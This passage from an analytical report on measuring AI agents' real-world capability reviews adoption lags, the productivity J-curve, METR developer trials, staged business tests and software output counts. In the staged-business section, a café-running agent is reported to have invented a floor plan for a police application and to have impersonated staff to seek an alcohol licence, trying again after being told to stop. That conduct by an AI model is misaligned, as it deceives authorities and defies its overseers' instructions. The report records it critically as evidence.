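where *y* is the logarithm of the amount in use (telephones, say), *t* is the year, τ is the year of invention, and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a country adopts the technology and then levels off. If growth in telephones is tailing off quickly, the country must have started recently, and the model assigns it a long lag. The method is clever but fragile. Only 57% of the pairs of country and technology gave estimates that were both plausible and precise, and the averages leave out the rest.

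| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across the whole dataset, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending this trend to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, gives a typical lag of about eight years. Fink and colleagues also fitted a separate line to inventions since 1990, and extending it to 2022 gives a lag of less than two years. That line is based on three generations of mobile network, which may be a poor guide to other technologies.

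Part of the apparent speed-up is probably an artefact. The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the first commercial network, so the average can't yet include a country that takes 20 years to adopt it. Starting dates also matter. Electric cars look slow because their adoption time is measured from a 1973 General Motors prototype. But the speed-up is probably partly real, since personal computers spread much faster than cars, and both have been around long enough to measure.

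These lags also don't measure how much people use a technology. A country with a few thousand computers counts as having adopted them, even if its firms still do their accounts on paper. Using an agent to draft one email a week would likewise count as adoption, but it would not be a sign of autonomous capability.

### Which records moved first

Jovanovic and Rousseau followed several American records through both the electrical and the computing eras. Counting from their starting dates of 1894 and 1971, the order was:

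| Record | Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | no sudden fall in the early 1890s | fell in 1973–74, after 2 years |
| New stock-market listings | surged from 1895, after 1 year | surged from 1977, after 6 years |
| Patents per person | surged from 1900, after 6 years | surged from 1977, after 6 years |
| Output per hour | grew faster from 1918, after 24 years | grew faster from about 1997, after 26 years |

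New firms and new inventions appeared roughly two decades before the productivity gains. This makes sense, because a new firm, unlike an incumbent, has no old machinery to write off and no routines to change. In the early years of electrification, investment by firms new to the stock market was particularly high compared with investment in the economy as a whole.

As early warnings, though, these records were less useful than the table suggests. Patenting also rose after the American Civil War and the Second World War, and an observer at the time would have had to decide whether those rises signaled a new technology. Changes in patent law could also cause a rise, although research that Jovanovic and Rousseau cite found that changes in individual countries' policies did not explain the surge of the 1990s. Industries with more new listings ended up slightly more electrified, but with only 15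 industries the relationship was far from statistically significant. Jovanovic and Rousseau found the same weak pattern for computers.

Share prices are the hardest to interpret. In theory, investors mark down existing firms when they realise that a new technology will make their equipment obsolete. The fall of 1973–74 fits, and Hobijn and Jovanovic found that it was related to how heavily industries later invested in computing. But an oil crisis also began in 1973, and nothing similar happened to share prices when electricity arrived. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought investors had probably come to expect the gains from electricity gradually. If so, when investors already expect a technology, its arrival may have no visible effect on share prices.

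Close equivalents of modern benchmarks existed in 1769 and 1894. An engineer could weigh the coal an engine burned, and a buyer could later compare computing prices from year to year. These measures improved decades before productivity did. Relative to other prices, computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and the end of the century, while electricity became about ten times cheaper over a longer period. On this evidence, direct measurements of a technology nearly always show progress before economic records do, as long as outsiders can make the measurements.

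### Redesigning the factory

The usual explanation for electricity's delay is that owners first used it as a substitute for steam. In a steam-powered mill, a central engine turned long shafts that drove each machine. When New England textile firms first bought electric motors, many used a motor to turn the same shafts. This saved some effort, but the factory's layout stayed the same.

The larger gains came after about 1915, when machines with their own motors became common and power grids reached more places. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the work. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid people. Owners hesitated to scrap equipment that still worked, and some may not have seen how much would have to change. New limits on immigration then made American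 workers more expensive, which gave owners another reason to reorganise. Without that rise in wages, the delay might have been longer, so the timing may not have depended on the technology alone.

### The productivity J-curve

The second explanation is mismeasurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argued that a general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in new processes, new business models and staff skills, which national accounts measure badly. This work takes up employees' time straight away, but statisticians record little or no output from it. In the early years, productivity therefore looks lower than it is. Later, firms benefit from these unrecorded investments, and productivity growth looks higher than it is. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, like a letter J.

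Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. When a new technology arrives, five of them spend three years redesigning how the others work. Each year of redesign by one worker is worth one unit and raises output by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Gain from earlier redesign | Recorded output | Output including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
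| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 96 | 101 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 103 |

Recorded output falls by 5% in the first year, although the economy is producing as much as before. In the fourth year it rises by 6%, although the true increase is 1%. Economists usually make this correction to total factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs, including capital and labour. The fifteen units of redesign then count as capital too, and the official figures overstate growth in year 4 by even more, because they count as productivity growth a gain that firms had already paid for.

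Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated in the 2018 version of the paper that the corrected level of US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is a large error for a country whose productivity often grows by only 1% or 2% a year. The gap was still widening decades after firms began buying computers. Software accounted for more of it than hardware. The effect of AI was small at that time, but rising.

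The J-curve convincingly explains how a delay can appear in the figures, but it is a poor tool for forecasting. In the example, a useless technology that wasted five workers' time would also cut recorded output to 95, and output would stay there for the next two years instead of rising to 96 and 97. With monthly or yearly noise of a couple of points, nobody could tell the two cases apart before year 4. Unless somebody has measured the hidden investment separately, an enthusiast can attribute any disappointing statistic to it.

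### Whether AI agents will take as long

The sceptical position takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and both of those changed the world. They argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and warned readers against adopting the view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them.

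By November 2026 the position had become more explicit about fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to work on making trials faster. They also mention self-driving cars, which people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and a better model would do little to reduce that resistance.

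If they are right, real-world records are poor early warnings of capability, and benchmarks are relatively good ones.

The opposing view, which Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism, is that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Its supporters include heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress within a few years, and some of the industry's harshest critics. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Kapoor and colleagues' essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be correct.

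A more modest objection is that even agents short of superintelligence might speed up their own adoption. A capable agent might do some of the work of redesigning a factory, which a dynamo could not do, and of training its users, which a personal computer could not do. In the J-curve example, if agents did four-fifths of the redesign at negligible cost, three workers could finish all fifteen units in one year. Recorded output would fall to 97 and reach 103 the year after, so the gain would arrive two years sooner. Agents that take instructions in ordinary language are also easier to learn to use. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought learning to use the machine was probably the main barrier to personal computers, which American homes acquired about as quickly as they had acquired electricity, although the price of computing was falling far faster.

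*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* gives another reason not to apply the old lags directly to AI agents. Most research on these technologies stresses what they have in common, especially the cost to each firm of inventing new ways of working around them. But the technologies do different things. Steam provided power, and the internet made communication easier. If agents provide labour, including the labour of reorganising a firm, they reduce the cost that slowed the adoption of the others.

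The main question is whether agents are good at this kind of work, and so far the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues. Reorganising a firm is an open-ended task with no automatic check on the answer, and they see a growing gap between AI performance on such tasks and on tasks with verifiable results. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. An agent that can't yet judge which research question is worth pursuing probably can't judge which department a company should close. Agents could improve quickly, and the delay for office work would then shrink as their capability grew.

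The delay will also vary between kinds of work. Software firms already work on computers and can try a new agent in an afternoon, so they don't face the long wait there was for cheaper engines and wired factories. Hospitals have to satisfy regulators and their own doctors, so the earlier delays look like a reasonable guide for them. New firms can skip most of the reorganisation, as they did in the 1890s. If agents can do long tasks unaided, code repositories and small new firms should therefore change years before national productivity does.

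## Controlled trials, staged tests and surveys

Researchers can measure the effects of an AI tool before firms reorganise by giving it to people who are already doing a job. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly choose which tasks may be done with the tool, so a difference between the two groups of tasks comes from either the tool or luck. A rise in interest rates, which would distort payroll records, affects both groups equally.

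A controlled trial sits between a benchmark and an economic statistic. It has a defined set of tasks and a measure chosen beforehand, like a benchmark, but the tasks are real work that somebody wanted done anyway, like the work behind a statistic. There is almost no response delay because the experimenters put the tool to use themselves. The main drawback is cost, which METR (2026) expects to rise because doing a task without AI takes more and more extra effort.

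Most trials measure how much AI helps a person rather than its autonomous capability. Staged tests, in which an agent runs a shop or completes a commission alone, come closer to measuring that capability.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Early studies of AI coding tools found large gains. In one, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but they were building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the model's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or finished changes in real work and found increases of 14% to 51%. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, since AI may write wordier code and programmers may split one change into several.

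Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by setting the tasks first. At METR, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making fixes that reviewers asked for afterwards.

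The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. The developers forecast −24%, and after the study they estimated −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On a job that takes two hours by hand, they would have believed that they finished in about 1 hour 36 minutes, when they had really taken about 2 hours 23. Experts who read a detailed description of the trial did no better: economists predicted 39% less time and machine-learning specialists 38% less.

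To find out why, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 features of the setting. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown and that six did not, while the evidence on the other ten was unclear. Many of the contributing features were specific to the setting, so the result is a poor guide to how AI would help a newcomer to a small project.

At $150 an hour and about two hours a task, the developers' pay alone came to roughly $74,000, and the interval was still 37 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many tasks.

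### The second trial and the developers who refused

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
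| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means less time, so the estimated effect had reversed from a slowdown to a speedup, although both new intervals include zero. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

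METR (2026) nevertheless called the signal unreliable, because developers had begun to avoid the half of the trial that barred AI. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held some tasks back. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

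A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if developers hold back those three tasks, the trial will measure 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

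### What the refusal signals

The refusal is decent evidence that developers valued the tools, because they turned down paid work rather than just answering a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence that the tools made them faster, because developers in the first trial also thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. One developer in the second trial compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but people might refuse to go back to walking for comfort alone.

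Engineers may also be out of practice at working without AI. According to *cyborg evals*, an essay on LessWrong, an engineer who is used to AI is now significantly slower without it than engineers were before language models. The essay gives the example of a METR task that took people eight hours in 2024 and would take them 20 today. If so, comparisons with unaided work overstate the benefit of AI, whereas held-back tasks lead to understating it. The same problem would affect benchmarks. If METR timed new tasks on today's engineers working without AI, a model's measured time horizon could be up to two and a half times longer even if the model hadn't improved.

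The refusal did not give an earlier warning than the test scores. METR's recruiters presumably noticed it in 2025, but METR did not publish it until February 2026, the same month as its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some developers worked on something else while an agent did the task, and then had trouble reporting how long the task had taken them. METR treated this multitasking as a measurement problem, but it is also a sign of autonomy, because working that way makes sense only if the agent needs little attention. Regularly counting how many agents a developer runs at once would measure autonomous capability more directly than recording the time per task.

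Experimenters can also compare one AI model with another, so that no one has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

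Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra wants AI companies to run trials on their own staff when they roll out internal tools. This seems practical, because a company rarely gives everyone a new model on the same day and could choose at random who gets it first.

### Agents in charge of a business

In staged tests, an agent runs something without a human worker. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviewed the main ones in July. The most artificial is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine and must make as much money as it can. Models finished with about $10,000 by mid-2026, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The winning strategy is to bargain suppliers down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin goods, but the models don't step back from daily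 trading to work that out. Some newer models scored lower because their training had made them less willing to cheat, so a lower score doesn't always mean lower ability.

Andon Labs, the company behind two of the real businesses, put one agent in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco:

- The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outdoors. It invented the floor plan for that application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under a colleague's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them. In two months the café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
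- The shop's agent, Luna, coped fairly well with daily operations but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. When it ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom, it put the spare ones on sale. After about three months the shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

These losses are hard to interpret because most new cafés run by people also close within a few years, and nobody opened a comparison café in Stockholm with the same money and an inexperienced human manager. The mistakes are better evidence than the losses. A person who bought the eggs would have been only careless, but one who faked a floor plan and twice impersonated a colleague would probably have lost the job. Wiblin would see a shop that made a profit and performed comparably to human managers as a major sign that agents were close to doing whole jobs. It would need to happen several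 times, since a single shop could succeed because of a lucky location.

In the AI Village, models work alone or together on public projects. They raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment, and drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to rescue them. Newer ones plan too much and do too little. AA-Briefcase, a test launched in mid-2026, gives models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. Fable 5 scored highest but fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

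### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has a much larger sample. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

If Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon carried over to freelance work, the model should have completed roughly half of these projects, but it completed 4.17%. According to the Center for AI Safety, part of the gap arises because agents' success on these projects doesn't fall as the human working time rises, so a single time horizon can't describe it. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly.

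The index was also slow to move and then moved suddenly. In mid-2026 HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* still described a score below 5% after six months. In July GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 about 16%. (The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, as Import AI (2026) reported. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The figure is now 15.8%.)

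Some of the jump came from better testing. The agents now had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* judged that the first round had probably understated what models could do. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others.

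Those budgets help explain why a score of 15.8% could have no visible effect on freelance earnings. The average project was worth $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), excluding the cost of checking the work. The true cost is lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would still gain little without knowing in advance which projects an agent could handle.

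Checking the work also takes a lot of effort, because failures can look like successes. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude and malformed. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center for AI Safety displayed would have satisfied a client. An AI judge calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than double the human judges' score. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to track progress, but its absolute scores are unreliable.

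This weakens one of the most striking results of 2026. GDPval is OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, people scored the answers, and the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the professional's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but by then the graders were AI models. The improvement is probably real, since AI graders had still preferred the human answers less than a year earlier, but its size is much less certain.

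Epoch AI also cautions that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean that whole jobs had been automated, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Hong's results with Epoch AI's own office work suggest the same.

### Why use, belief and measured effect diverge

Surveys are cheap and quick, and they can cover companies that would never agree to a trial. But they mix up whether people use AI, how much they think it helps, and how much it really helps.

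Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

A researcher can honestly report both that AI nearly doubled their speed and that it barely raised the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build in two hours a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand, and spends the other 38 hours of the week as usual. Without AI, the same output would have taken 78 hours, so the researcher seems to be almost twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as four hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 42 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, a gain of 5%. The two figures differ because people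 use AI for some tasks that would have taken too long to be worth doing by hand.

Some answers are too high. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Respondents also remembered AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when that trial was measuring a 19% slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to discount the remembered figure.

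The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some respondents, which would give evidence closer to the developers' refusal than answers to a hypothetical question do.

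In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, by contrast, nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment. This can be reconciled with the technical workers' answers. If 5% of a firm's staff become 1.4 times as productive and nobody else changes, the firm's output per worker rises by 2%, which an executive could easily miss in a year of changing sales and prices. A bottleneck elsewhere in the work may also limit the gain, as in the study covered by MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), where developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software released.

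For early warning, changes in such answers matter more than their level. If the same people answer the same question every few months, a constant tendency to exaggerate mostly cancels out. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, who expect their gain to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

### LEAP, a panel that makes checkable forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast what will happen in six months, one year and five years. According to Mogensen and Stockton, they forecast benchmark scores as well as real-world signs, such as whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI and whether AI will be able to plan a real-world event. Cotra thinks that combining predictions, the reasoning behind them and a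 later check on who was right may be the most flexible forecasting tool available.

A standard way to check forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one panellist gave an event a 70% chance and another gave it 20%, and it happens, they score 0.09 and 0.64. A single question is weak evidence, because the second panellist may just have been unlucky. Over many questions, the scores begin to show whose view of AI is more accurate, provided the camps disagree on those questions.

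The wording of questions is a harder problem. Before making a forecast, a forecaster would need to know whether something like the AI Village's gathering of 23 people in a park counts as an event that an AI planned. Experts can also get forecasts wrong, as economists and machine-learning specialists did when they predicted the wrong direction for the result of METR's first trial. The five-year questions matter most for preparing, but their scores will arrive too late to help.

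## Counts of code, releases and apps

Forecasters on a panel like LEAP need outcomes that somebody records anyway, and few people record their work as thoroughly as programmers do. They save each change to a program with a date and a name, and many of them do so in public on GitHub, a website with about 395 million public repositories. (A repository holds a project's files and their history.)

Agents should leave their first public traces in these counts because programming is what they do best. Wiblin attributes this to the ease of checking code and to two commercial reasons: programmers are expensive, and AI companies want faster programming for their own research. Programmers also adopt new tools quickly, so the response delay should be short.

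### What each count measures

Software passes through several stages between the keyboard and the user, and most of them have a public count.

| Count | One unit | How it can rise without more useful software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | a line that somebody adds or changes | agents write wordier code |
| Commits | a saved bundle of related changes | programmers save smaller bundles more often |
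| Pull requests | a request to review some changes and merge them into a project | programmers split one change into several requests |
| Packages | a reusable component on a public registry, such as PyPI for the Python language | people upload spam or abandon a package after a day |
| Releases | a numbered version for people to install | a project gives every small fix its own number |
| Downloads | one copy fetched | programs update themselves automatically |

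Measures of code output depend heavily on the unit. In the winter of 2025–2026, a developer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that the agent had written all of their contributions for thirty days. The totals, reprinted in the newsletter *AI #149*, were 259 pull requests, 497 commits, 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. Counting both additions and removals gives 78,000 lines, but the net increase was only 2,000.

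### From lines to releases

In the largest study of these stages, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a pull request. Demirer and colleagues dated each developer's first use from internal records at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, or from traces in public code.

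Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a plain before-and-after comparison would give the tool credit for the busy spell. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today probably use it in private. The effect in a given week is

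effect = A/A₀ − C/C₀

where *A* is the adopter's output that week, *A₀* is the adopter's weekly average over the 11 weeks before adoption, and *C* and *C₀* are the same quantities for the match. If an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 12 while the match goes from 5 to 6, the effect is 2.4 − 1.2, or +120%. People experiment heavily in the first week with a new agent, so the main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30:

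| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

The running total for commits goes from about 40% with autocomplete to 140% with interactive agents and 180% with all three. These totals are sums of separate estimates on different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed in 2022 and made about 18 commits a week, while agent adopters made about six.

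The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total number of commits rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, so total output on GitHub grew by less than the percentages in the table.

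The release figures are the weakest. Demirer and colleagues had to drop anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 Claude Code adopters. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they were certain to show no effect.

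Demirer and colleagues fitted the weak-link formula to explain why the gains shrink, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. They used only the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They also gave the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 in the earlier example. With these values, even unlimited code would raise files by 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by 9%.

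Interactive agents exceeded those ceilings at every stage, so they were probably also helping with later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. This excess is a better sign of autonomous capability than any of the raw counts, because a tool that only produced code faster couldn't cause it. The evidence is still rough, because two parameters fitted to five data points give only an imprecise estimate of a ceiling.

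Two checks support the main findings. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, were making 23% more commits after the same number of weeks, so developers adopting tools during busy periods explains at most a small part of the 109% increase. The average commit also did not get shorter after adoption, as it would have if people were just saving their work more often. But the study covers only public repositories, and a comparison with Microsoft's records showed that 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent had been identified from public traces. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves and does not directly measure quality.

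### Which commits come from agents

Outsiders could not tell which lines came from autocomplete, but agents often leave visible traces. Claude Code adds a line to each commit that names Claude as co-author, and some agents have GitHub accounts. Programmers also leave instruction files for agents in their projects, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for these traces, using rules for more than 50 agents. In February 2026 they estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used an agent. Large and mature projects had done so about as often as small ones, although young projects were more likely to have used one. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than purely human ones, and mostly added features or fixed bugs.

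These methods miss a lot, because users can switch the signature off. In an extreme case, the census in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributed 843 commits to Codex as of late 2025, whereas Demirer and colleagues found about 40,000 developers who had adopted it, by looking for pull requests from branches whose names begin with "codex/". The same census found about 886,000 Claude Code commits in its latest snapshot, while *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) gathered 7.8 million from the tool's first 13 months. *Agent or Human?* (2026) addresses the harder problem of recognising agents' commits that carry no signature.

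The trend in AI-credited commits is more reliable than the level, provided that habits of crediting AI stay the same. In the projects the census tracked, the share of commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 16.46 million public commits with an AI credit in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code was credited in 87% of them, no doubt partly because it adds the credit by default.

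A commit signed by an agent is evidence that someone used the agent, but it doesn't show how much help the agent needed. A person may have corrected the agent twenty times before the commit, or may never have read the code.

### New packages, and what customers still buy

Malo and colleagues separate leading indicators, which describe what agents can do and how much software people create, from lagging ones, which describe what customers buy. The leading indicators rose sharply. New packages on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, grew by 39% a year before ChatGPT, 19% a year between ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, and 123% a year after that. On PyPI the corresponding figures were 26%, 1% and 23%, so agents only returned growth there to roughly its old rate.

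Spam could produce a jump like this, so Malo and colleagues also counted only packages whose makers had kept working on them. For PyPI, this meant a second release within 90 days. Growth still accelerated on all four registries they examined. But the best-fitting date for the change differs between registries, which makes it hard to attribute the change to one event. They also mention interest rates and changes in American tax rules on software development as other possible explanations.

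In GitHub's own data, code uploads in the first quarter of 2026 were 80% higher than a year earlier, compared with a usual annual rise of about 15%. The increase came at about the same time as the winter's new models. Uploads rose in 99% of the 184 economies in the data, which makes an American tax change less likely to be the main cause.

The lagging indicators hardly moved. American firms spent 14.0% of their software investment on programs they built for themselves in 2022 and 13.3% in 2025, while the share going to packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. National statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the in-house figure would not change if the same staff built twice as much with agents. A better sign is a mid-2026 McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least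 one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents, though nobody checked whether the replacements worked.

Programmers asked about 113,000 questions a month on the help site Stack Overflow in 2022, but only 986 in September 2026. The monthly number had already fallen by 37% between 2017 and 2022, and chatbots that only answer questions could explain much of the later decline.

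### Apps and books

According to Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, the yearly number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reported the firm's count for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, up 84% from a year earlier. The total for the first half of 2026 was about 560,000, double that of the first half of 2025. This implies roughly 324,000 new apps in the second quarter, so growth was still speeding up. Downloads rose by just 2% over the same half-year, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

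Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026) points out that developers added 1.1 million apps to the App Store in 2016, about the current yearly pace, without coding agents. Sensor Tower's percentages imply closer to 890,000 for 2016, so 2026 may or may not set a record. Under either figure, developers could have produced this year's number of new apps without agents.

Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in Apple's store, Google's Android store, Chrome's browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline, and SourceForge didn't change. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't go up in any of the four. The share of iPhone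 apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Many of the new apps are probably bad, but flat use is weaker evidence of that than it looks. People have limited time for their phones, and they find apps through search rankings and recommendations that don't grow with the number of apps. Even if agents were making excellent apps, total downloads might barely rise for a year or two. Demirer and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of poor quality and limited attention, and they had little more than a year of data on agents.

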